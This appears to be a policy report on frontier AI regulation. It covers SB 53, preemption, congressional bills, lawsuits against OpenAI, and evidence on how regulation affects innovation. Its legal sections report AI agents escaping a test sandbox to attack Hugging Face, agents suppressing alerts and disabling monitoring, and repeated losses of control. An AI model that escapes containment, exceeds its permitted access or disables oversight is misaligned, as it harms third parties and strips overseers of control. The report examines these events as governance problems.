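The American fines are better at deterring companies from skipping required paperwork. If a company could save $100,000 in staff time by not writing a required report, SB 53's maximum penalty would deter it as long as the chance of detection was above 10%. But concealing an embarrassing incident could be worth far more, in which case the fine would again be too small.

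SB 53 probably deters the largest developers mainly by making a breach public and official, which could lose them business and support private lawsuits, and the fine adds little to that deterrence.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

California had not announced any fines under SB 53 by early December 2026. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, and it had not announced any fines by December either.

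These laws came closest to a test after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026). His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

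In November, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). But the title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* bases the case on older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance, not on SB 53's own chapter.

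OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers during a test of their hacking abilities. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in. The law's definition of a critical safety incident excluded it. A loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody reported an injury. Other harm counts only if a catastrophic risk has materialised. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without causing harm, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

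Lawmakers chose this limit in the late amendments that also lowered the fine, restricting several kinds of critical incident to those that cause actual harm. This spared companies from reporting every alarming test result, but it also excluded the near misses from which regulators in other industries learn most. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that leaving out such an attack was a mistake.

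In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The November recommendations included mandatory outside testing both during training and before release, wider incident reporting, and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model. California could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

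Newsom had also signed two laws on AI auditors in September. SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent organisations that check AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public registry, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may assess whether a company's controls comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). This addresses a gap in the White House accord, which does not define an auditor. However, SB 53 does not require developers to hire an auditor. An earlier version of the bill did, but the legislature removed the requirement, according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* by Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025).

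Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports by whistleblowers. Both summaries will be anonymized, so they will show how often companies report problems but not which companies do.

### The attempt to override state laws

Federal preemption would remove most of these state rules. In July 2025 Congress rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Supporters then tried to add preemption to a defence bill. In a joint letter, 36 attorneys general from both parties opposed this attempt, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). They argued that states should be free to protect residents while Congress was still working on AI.

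After that attempt also failed, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it found most burdensome and to withhold some broadband funding from the states that have them. He also asked officials to draft a federal law to replace the state laws.

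An executive order cannot repeal a state statute; only Congress or a court can displace one. The order therefore worked mainly as a threat of lawsuits and lost funding. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but the threat did not stop the states from passing AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the order, Illinois passed its own law the next year, and California added its auditor laws in September. In November 2026, Singer and colleagues published guidance on how California should implement SB 53.

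The dispute returned to Congress in June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Preemption has a reasonable purpose, since fifty different sets of rules would cost companies more than one, and a state can affect people far outside its borders. But Congress could replace a working state law with a weaker federal one, or with none, and then take years to correct the mistake. SB 53 allows for a compromise on incident reports, under which California can accept a federal standard at least as strict as its own. A company that chooses to follow that standard then breaks state law if it fails to meet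 it.

### Three proposals before Congress

By December 2026 members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in where they place most of the control.

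| Proposal | Distinctive design |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan revised it | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

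The FRONTIER Act is closest to SB 53's disclosure approach, but it would also let officials block a model. Because the act sets no safety standards, companies would find it harder to predict which results would lead officials to do so.

Under SB 53, a company can release a model and face a fine later. The MONITOR Act would instead require officials to approve a model before release, so the company could not profit from releasing it early. This would largely solve the problem of small fines, but it would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. Approval also comes late in development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models, so a rule that applied only at release would not have stopped them.

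The SAFE AI Act could reach such models because its evaluators would already be inside the company. It would also make a developer liable when a model does something unintended that harms a third party. Liability gives a company a reason to avoid harming outsiders, but only up to the amount it can pay, which may be far less than the cost of a catastrophe. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long time in a field where the leading models change every few months.

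None of the three is law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and their leaders have called for a bill, but the White House could be unreceptive, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for a federal law: requirements for risk assessment; testing and auditing; embedded evaluators; a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement; and wider limits on the pace of frontier development. The requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing extend what SB 53 and the White House accord already cover. The two limits on speed are much more ambitious and resemble the common rule in Gan's model, which slows every company equally.

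Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He argues that complying with regulation should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both points with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and would accept preemption of state law only in the narrow areas that a federal law covers.

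Anthropic's position has not always been clear. In June the company urged Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. In October a draft bill that Anthropic had privately shown to lawmakers leaked. It would have overridden some state laws and allowed the government to block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

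These figures come from California's definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 uses them to decide which risks a company must assess, whereas the draft used them to limit when officials could act. An official who found a model's safeguards seriously inadequate, but could not show that a disaster was imminent, would have had no power to intervene. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it already was to prevent a dangerous release. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company promised to revise the bill after the backlash.

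OpenAI has focused on making rules consistent. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter from the company to Newsom, asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state law if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued that federal testers have access to secret information and national security expertise that a state cannot match. He added that Chinese developers would probably ignore California's rules and gain from any burden on their American rivals.

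The argument about duplication is sound, because writing the same report three times doesn't improve safety. But OpenAI's proposal would have rewarded companies for signing an agreement rather than keeping it. SB 53's rule on incident reports is safer because it treats a company as compliant only to the extent that the company meets the federal standard. OpenAI has since moved towards binding rules. In September 2026 it backed California's auditor laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, according to Xinhua.

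### Outdated rules, incumbents and expert staff

A common objection to AI legislation is that it will soon be outdated. The American Enterprise Institute responds that disclosure requirements stay useful longer than detailed technical rules, because a company can update its safeguards without waiting for lawmakers. SB 53 also requires a yearly review, starting by January 2027, of whether its definitions still cover frontier AI. The reviewers can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

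Thresholds based on computing power are the part of these laws most likely to age badly, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing. SB 53 reduces this problem by counting the computing used for later training as well as the original run. Its most obvious failure so far, not covering the Hugging Face break-in, resulted from lawmakers' decision to exclude incidents without serious harm rather than from the computing threshold. They could have decided otherwise in 2025.

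Another worry is regulatory capture, in which a law or regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Large companies could benefit by supporting costly rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. SB 53 guards against this by exempting smaller developers from its main duties. The industry's behaviour doesn't fit the theory well either. According to the analysis for the California Assembly, Anthropic supported an earlier version of the bill, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups wanted amendments.

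The evidence is stronger for the opposite form of capture, in which companies weaken a law and so reduce demand for a stricter one. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Hashim feared that Anthropic's draft bill would likewise forestall stronger rules in Congress later. This resembles the model by Maxwell and colleagues, but with a weak law in place of a voluntary pledge. Supporters of SB 53 can reply that the stronger SB 1047 was vetoed, so the realistic alternative in 2025 may have been no law.

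Officials may also lack the expertise to enforce these laws. A framework can run to dozens of pages of technical argument, and the people best able to judge it can usually earn more at the company that wrote it. California's Attorney General planned in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Cease and colleagues. Approved private auditors could add to the state's capacity, but an auditor that depends on developers for income has a reason not to offend them.

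Both government agencies and AI companies recruit people with such expertise. After working on the report by Singer and colleagues, one contributor joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. Another went to Anthropic, and an adviser went to OpenAI. Such moves can give a regulator staff who understand the industry, but they can also leave it negotiating with its former advisers. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's auditor laws because national and international standards for AI audits were still developing. The state may therefore train its auditors in methods that soon have to change.

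## How courts can enforce a company's safety promises

SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, so California's Attorney General sued the company under much older laws that apply to every kind of business. Under some of those laws, a voluntary safety promise can be evidence in a lawsuit or the grounds for one.

### Five legal routes

The table gives the general position in the United States, though the details vary by state.

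| Route | What the plaintiff must prove | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|
| Deception under consumer protection law | The company said something likely to mislead the public on a point that matters to them | State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and, in many states, people who lost money as a result |
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused foreseeable injury or property damage | The people or businesses it harmed |
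| Public nuisance | The company unreasonably interfered with a right that the whole public shares, such as safety | Public officials, and private parties who suffered a special harm of their own |
| Contract | The company broke an enforceable promise | The other party, and sometimes a third party whom the contract aimed to benefit |
| Securities fraud | The company knowingly or recklessly misled investors on an important point, and they lost money | Investors who traded its shares, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which need not prove a loss |

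A deception claim is the most direct way to enforce a public pledge, but it penalises a company for misleading people rather than for breaking its word. The statement "We monitor every test" is false as soon as one test goes unmonitored. But a company that breaks the promise "We will monitor every test" has generally deceived people only if it never meant to keep the promise, or went on advertising it after it had stopped keeping it. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did with its general promise to pause, is therefore hard to sue for deception. Courts also tend to dismiss suits over vague boasts such as "safety is our priority", so precise statements, which are the most useful to outsiders, also carry the most legal risk for the company.

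Plaintiffs can combine several legal claims in one lawsuit. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts: four for deceptive or unfair practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for misrepresentation and public nuisance. The complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page on parental controls, according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026).

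A company can be negligent without breaking a promise. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. Promises still matter because a court has to decide what reasonable care means for a new technology, and courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If most frontier developers let outsiders test their models before release, a developer that skips this step could have trouble defending itself in court, even if it never signed a pledge.

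Following common practice is not a complete defence, because a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 an American appeals court found tugboat owners negligent for not carrying working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, even though the industry had no general custom of carrying them.

One of the hypothetical cases in the 2024 article resembles what later happened at OpenAI. Researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought it plausible that the developer would be liable. A developer is usually not liable for harm nobody could have foreseen, but AI companies have publicly warned of many of these dangers, so that defence is harder to use.

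Negligence law has serious limits as a way to control frontier AI. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that an AI model was involved. Cases can take years, and most end in settlements, which create no precedent. Victims also cannot recover more than the company can pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that lawsuits should supplement regulation. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability should have the main role because it directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people.

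Under public nuisance law, officials can ask a court to order the removal of a danger before it injures anyone. The law's reach is uncertain. A California appeals court held in 2017 that paint makers had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was hazardous. Oklahoma's highest court took a narrower view in 2021 when it threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

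A pledge on a company's website is usually not a contract, since nobody has given anything in return for it. A customer who wants the right to sue needs the pledge written into a purchase agreement. Securities law becomes more important once a company sells shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026, because far more investors can then claim that safety statements misled them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

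In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. Hundreds of AI agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

In August a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection and privacy statutes, according to City & State PA (2026). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation and on 16 November sued OpenAI's main business and the nonprofit that controls it. By early December no court had ruled on his allegations.

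The California Attorney General relies on public nuisance and on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

The deception claim concerns what OpenAI said about its controls. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly, tested them in "sandboxes" secure enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage, and kept these tests under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from the models it was testing, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He also says the company has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

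Much may depend on OpenAI's exact words. OpenAI could truthfully say that it tests models in a sandbox even if the sandbox has a security flaw, but it could not truthfully say that models cannot escape once one has. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has to prove only that the company's statements were likely to mislead the public, not that it intended to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money.

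The nuisance claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI has said about safety, so the company could defeat the deception claim and still lose on nuisance. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing puts critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. At a press conference reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), he summarised the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards".

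The complaint's title page does not list SB 53 or OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Bonta's office among its legal grounds, and its opening paragraphs mention neither. SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law lets officials sue over a business practice that breaks another law. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies is close to what SB 53 prohibits, though SB 53 covers only a company's published framework. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported that a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with the model GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI disputed this. The group could not sue under SB 53 itself, because only the Attorney General can enforce it.

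Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53, the state's AI statute. But a court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation, so an AI company could face a much larger total fine under the Unfair Competition Law. For example, 100,000 violations could lead to a fine of $250 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 per violation.

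A court order could matter more than any money the company had to pay. If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor every test of a model's hacking abilities, a practice the company had described voluntarily would become a legal duty, and OpenAI would be in contempt of court if it stopped.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading AI developers had found. He said that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. The argument that other developers found the same problem has some force against the nuisance claim, because what other careful developers do is relevant to whether OpenAI's conduct was unreasonable, which the court must decide. It is a weak answer to the deception claim, because problems at other companies do not make OpenAI's own statements true.

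Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups seek a court order but no damages. They rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Private plaintiffs must also show that the practice cost them money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it had to spend resources responding to the practice.

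In an earlier case, a private plaintiff in Hawaii asked a court to restrain OpenAI. The company replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president rather than the courts, according to Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. That argument is stronger against a request to set safety standards for a whole technology than against a claim that one company misled its customers, which courts routinely decide.

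### Musk's suit over OpenAI's mission

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and gave it money in its early years. He later sued the company and Sam Altman, arguing that they had abandoned its founding purpose in pursuit of profit. A jury rejected the $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

A founder who wants to enforce a charity's mission has a weak legal position. Donors generally cannot sue over how a charity uses their gifts unless they attached specific conditions, because enforcement is the attorney general's job. A private plaintiff also cannot easily force the attorney general to take part. Musk added California Attorney General Bonta to his lawsuit against OpenAI, but Bonta asked the judge to remove him, arguing in part that the US Constitution limits suits against states in federal court (MLex's *California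 AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025)).

Another founder or donor might do better in court than Musk did if they had a signed agreement that set out the mission and the consequences of abandoning it. Unlike most donors, Musk also owned a competing AI company, which gave him a commercial reason to want OpenAI restrained.

The suit still made information public. OpenAI insiders had to testify under oath, including the chair of its safety committee, who described the delays the committee had requested. During the trial, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations cited the new evidence and urged Bonta to reopen his 2025 agreement with the company, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition could not force him to do so, but a failed private lawsuit can still give a public official evidence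 for a stronger lawsuit.

### Whether liability leads companies to promise less

After Florida's suit, lawyers writing in the National Law Review advised AI companies to close the gap between what they tell users and what they know internally. A company can do this by improving its safeguards, by admitting their weaknesses, or, more easily, by saying less about safety.

The more likely a company is to break a precise promise, the more tempted it is to avoid making one. Suppose the promise would bring in $50 million of extra business, and breaking it would cost $600 million in penalties and damages. A company with a 2% chance of breaking the promise expects to lose $12 million from lawsuits, so it still gains by promising. A company with a 10% chance expects to lose $60 million and does better to stay silent. Liability in this example discourages the promise that is less likely to be kept,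 which makes the remaining promises more believable. The public loses something, though, if a company stays silent only because it is attempting a safeguard that nobody has built before and is unsure it will succeed.

Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a company afraid of lawsuits may avoid investigating or documenting risks, since its records could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. In an extract published by The ALI Adviser in 2026, Ramakrishnan calls liability "actively perverse" in some respects because it can discourage such investigation, when society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

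California's complaint gives companies some grounds for this fear. Bonta cites OpenAI's report that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, as well as its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A rival's lawyers might well advise against publishing anything similar. But the threat of a lawsuit did not stop OpenAI from publishing both after Bonta had subpoenaed it. It may have been less open in private, since Bonta alleges that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered his subpoenas with little more than public information. The lawsuits are too recent to show whether companies have responded by making fewer or vaguer safety promises.

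Saying nothing about safety also carries legal risks. Negligence and nuisance claims do not depend on a promise, and a developer that says nothing about its testing may find it harder to persuade a jury that it was careful. Under securities law, buyers of newly issued shares can also sue if the company left an important risk out of its registration document. Days before its shares began trading, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofit groups quoted that warning in their suit against Anthropic the same week, but omitting it could have led to claims from shareholders.

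Lawmakers could also make openness safer for companies. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to investigate and document risks, and treating this work as evidence that they were not negligent. Another option they raise is strict liability for certain risks, which means a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The company would then gain much less by hiding evidence of carelessness, but strict liability could also discourage useful development.

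*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers seek certification from private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. That protection would not have helped OpenAI with the Hugging Face attack, which happened during OpenAI's own tests. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of such protection because a company that is safe from lawsuits once it meets a standard has less reason to exceed it.

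## Measured effects of binding rules on innovation

Safety laws and lawsuits make AI development more expensive, so they can discourage useful inventions as well as dangerous ones. Economists have measured this loss in several other industries. They have less to measure in frontier AI, because most laws targeting it took effect only in the past year or two.

### How a rule can reduce or increase innovation

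The most visible effect of a rule is its compliance cost, the money a company spends on lawyers, reports and tests. A rule can also delay a product while the company gathers evidence or waits for approval. It can prevent some companies from starting and some products from launching, and it can shift inventors' research towards whatever the rule rewards.

Suppose a project costs 100 and should bring in 120. A rule adds 5 to the cost and causes a delay that removes a tenth of the revenue, so the profit falls from 20 to 3. A second project that should bring in 110 at the same cost would have made 10 but would now lose 6, so the company drops it. A survey of compliance costs would include the 5 spent on the first project but miss the second project.

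A rule can also encourage investment by making future policy more predictable. Suppose investors see a 25% chance that a future government will ban the first project's product. The project's expected revenue falls from 120 to 90, below its cost of 100, so nobody builds it. Investors face a version of the hold-up problem, with the risk of a ban instead of a seizure. A clear rule that costs 5 but cuts the chance of a ban to 5% raises expected revenue to 114, leaving a profit of 9. If the rule also caused the delay in the first example, the project would lose about 2, so officials need to apply the rule quickly as well as clearly.

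Employment law provides some evidence for this argument. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) cite research by Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian which found that American laws against dismissal increased innovation. The explanation is that employees put more into an invention when their employer cannot threaten to fire them once the work is done. But other economists who studied the same legal changes found that employment and productivity fell.

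Binding rules may also increase customers' trust. American rules require more testing of medical devices than European rules do, and Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, found signs that buyers learned something valuable from the stricter American tests. The tests also raised the cost of entering the market and delayed entry. A bank that hesitates to use an AI model might likewise buy sooner if a trusted body had tested it, but for frontier AI this is still a prediction.

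### French companies with just under 50 employees

French labour law becomes much more demanding when a company reaches 50 employees. The company must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used this threshold to test whether companies innovate less to stay small.

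One study tracked the patents of 182,347 companies from 1994 to 2007, all of which had 10 to 100 employees at the start. The share of companies with a patent rose steadily with size, except for a drop among those with just under 50 employees.

Companies just below the threshold might differ from others for some unrelated reason, so the researchers also measured how companies responded to changes in foreign demand for the products they already exported. A company that was selling cars to China in 2000, for example, gained from the later boom there without having caused it. Among 20,640 exporting manufacturers, 10% growth in a company's export market led to about 1.1% more patents. Companies with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, which suggests that they were reluctant to grow past the threshold.

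Aghion and colleagues estimated the loss for the whole economy by treating the rules as a tax on profits, τ. In their model, innovation rises with company size (1 - τ)^(1/(η - 1)) times as fast above the threshold as below it, where η measures how steeply the cost of research rises as a company does more of it. This factor was 0.949 in the French data. With η at 1.5, a value from earlier research, (1 - τ)² = 0.949, so τ is about 2.6%. The model then implies that the rules reduce innovation by 5.7% and cut annual economic growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%.

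The drop below 50 employees appears in the data, but the 5.7% loss is an estimate that depends on the model. The loss is 9.2% if η is 1.3 and 2.9% if η is 2. Uncertainty about τ matters even more, since the middle half of the simulated estimates ran from about 1% to 10.5%. The model also treats the rules only as a tax, so it leaves out any benefits to workers.

Only patents for incremental improvements declined. A company that was going to cross the threshold for the extra burden had reason to try for an invention big enough to justify it. If frontier developers behave the same way, a fixed burden would discourage minor products more than major models. However, Griffith and Macartney compared countries and found that stricter employment protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation.

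A developer could limit its growth in the same way to stay below SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million. That seems unlikely, because a company growing at Anthropic's recent rate would go from $450 million to $500 million in about four weeks, and staying below the threshold would cost it far more than writing a safety framework.

### Apps and European data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It restricts how companies use personal data and applies to any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever it is based. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019.

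About a third of the apps on Google Play disappeared when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much as the total, which suggests that the missing apps were not only ones few people would have used. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that halves the number of attempts also removes many of the eventual successes. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the benefit to consumers would be 32% lower in the long run.

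Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google probably caused much of the fall in app numbers. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and more than 116,000 disappeared in one day, over a month before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters and had been shrinking at a similar rate beforehand. The original study had no comparison group of apps unaffected by the law, and one would have been hard to find because the law applies so widely.

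The criticism weakens the figure for disappearing apps more than the figure for new ones, because purging old apps doesn't directly stop anyone from launching another. The Oxford researchers suggest that Google's stricter reviews and new search methods also discouraged new apps, but they did not measure how much.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. These answers are good evidence that the law had some effect, but not nearly enough to confirm that it halved the number of new apps. However, the survey could not reach developers who had already given up.

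### Medical devices and carbon permits

Rules that require approval before sale are closer to the licensing proposals now before Congress. Stern studied how long American regulators took to approve new medical devices. According to a summary by the Smith School of Business, the extra delay for the first device of its kind used up 16 to 21% of the time its maker could expect to have the market to itself, and cost the maker at least 7% of the device's lifetime revenue. Companies short of money were 25 to 52% less common among the makers of these first devices than among the companies that followed them.

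Stern's evidence suggested that uncertainty about the regulator's requirements caused the delay, rather than the novelty of the devices. This supports the argument for clear rules, because a regulator could shorten the wait without lowering its standards by explaining what evidence it will accept. But removing requirements can also help innovation. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) compared types of device that American regulators had deregulated with types they had not. Deregulation led to more and better new technologies, especially from small companies, and to lower prices for medical procedures.

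A rule can also steer research towards what the public wants. The EU's carbon market requires power stations and factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) compares regulated companies with unregulated ones, which is possible because the market covers only installations that meet certain criteria. The market raised regulated companies' low-carbon innovation by as much as 10% and did not reduce their patents for other technologies. Because companies outside the market did not change their low-carbon patenting, the European total rose by just under 1%.

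A carbon price rewards a company for every tonne of emissions it avoids. SB 53 has no equivalent reward, because a developer that halves the chance of a disaster has the same duties as before. Liability for harm to third parties would come closer to rewarding reductions in risk, and so would a licensing system that approved safer models sooner.

### What it costs to comply with AI laws

Most estimates of the cost of the EU's AI Act concern ordinary business software, not frontier models. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, puts the cost at about €29,300 a year for each "high-risk" system, a category that includes AI for hiring and medicine. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and of up to 17% added to development costs.

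A cost of €400,000 could be a small company's budget for a whole product, but it would be about 0.1% of yearly revenue for the smallest developer subject to SB 53's main duties. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $60 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so even a cost a hundred times higher would take less than 0.1% of it. There is little reason to think the 17% figure applies to a frontier training run, where it would be an enormous sum, because legal advice and documentation do not become ten times as expensive when a company uses ten times as much computing power.

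The American state laws mainly require documents that large developers already produce. If a company needed 20 extra staff to comply, at $500,000 each, the $10 million total would be 2% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and less than 0.02% for Anthropic. These figures are illustrative, but the true cost would have to be many times higher to change what the largest companies can afford to research.

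Safeguards are a much greater burden than paperwork. OpenAI's voluntary monitoring, for example, used 20% more computing power. A law requiring such measures would significantly burden a developer that had avoided them, but add little for one that already had them.

High costs can also lead companies to look for ways around a rule. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that the AI Act's combination of compliance costs and heavy fines encourages companies to comply technically while avoiding as many of its requirements as they can. A frontier developer might do this by keeping the computing power used to train a model just below the Act's threshold.

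### AI models that reached Europe late or not at all

The best data on delays come from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share in the EU, about 26% of its releases.

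Of the 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets, GovAI tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or a lack of support for local languages. Data protection law was the most common obstacle, particularly the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video ran into more difficulty than text models.

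Few of the delays affected the best model available at the time, and none of those were in the UK. Europeans waited 71 days to use Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on the web while it was the highest-ranked model in the world, but European developers could build on it from the day of the American release.

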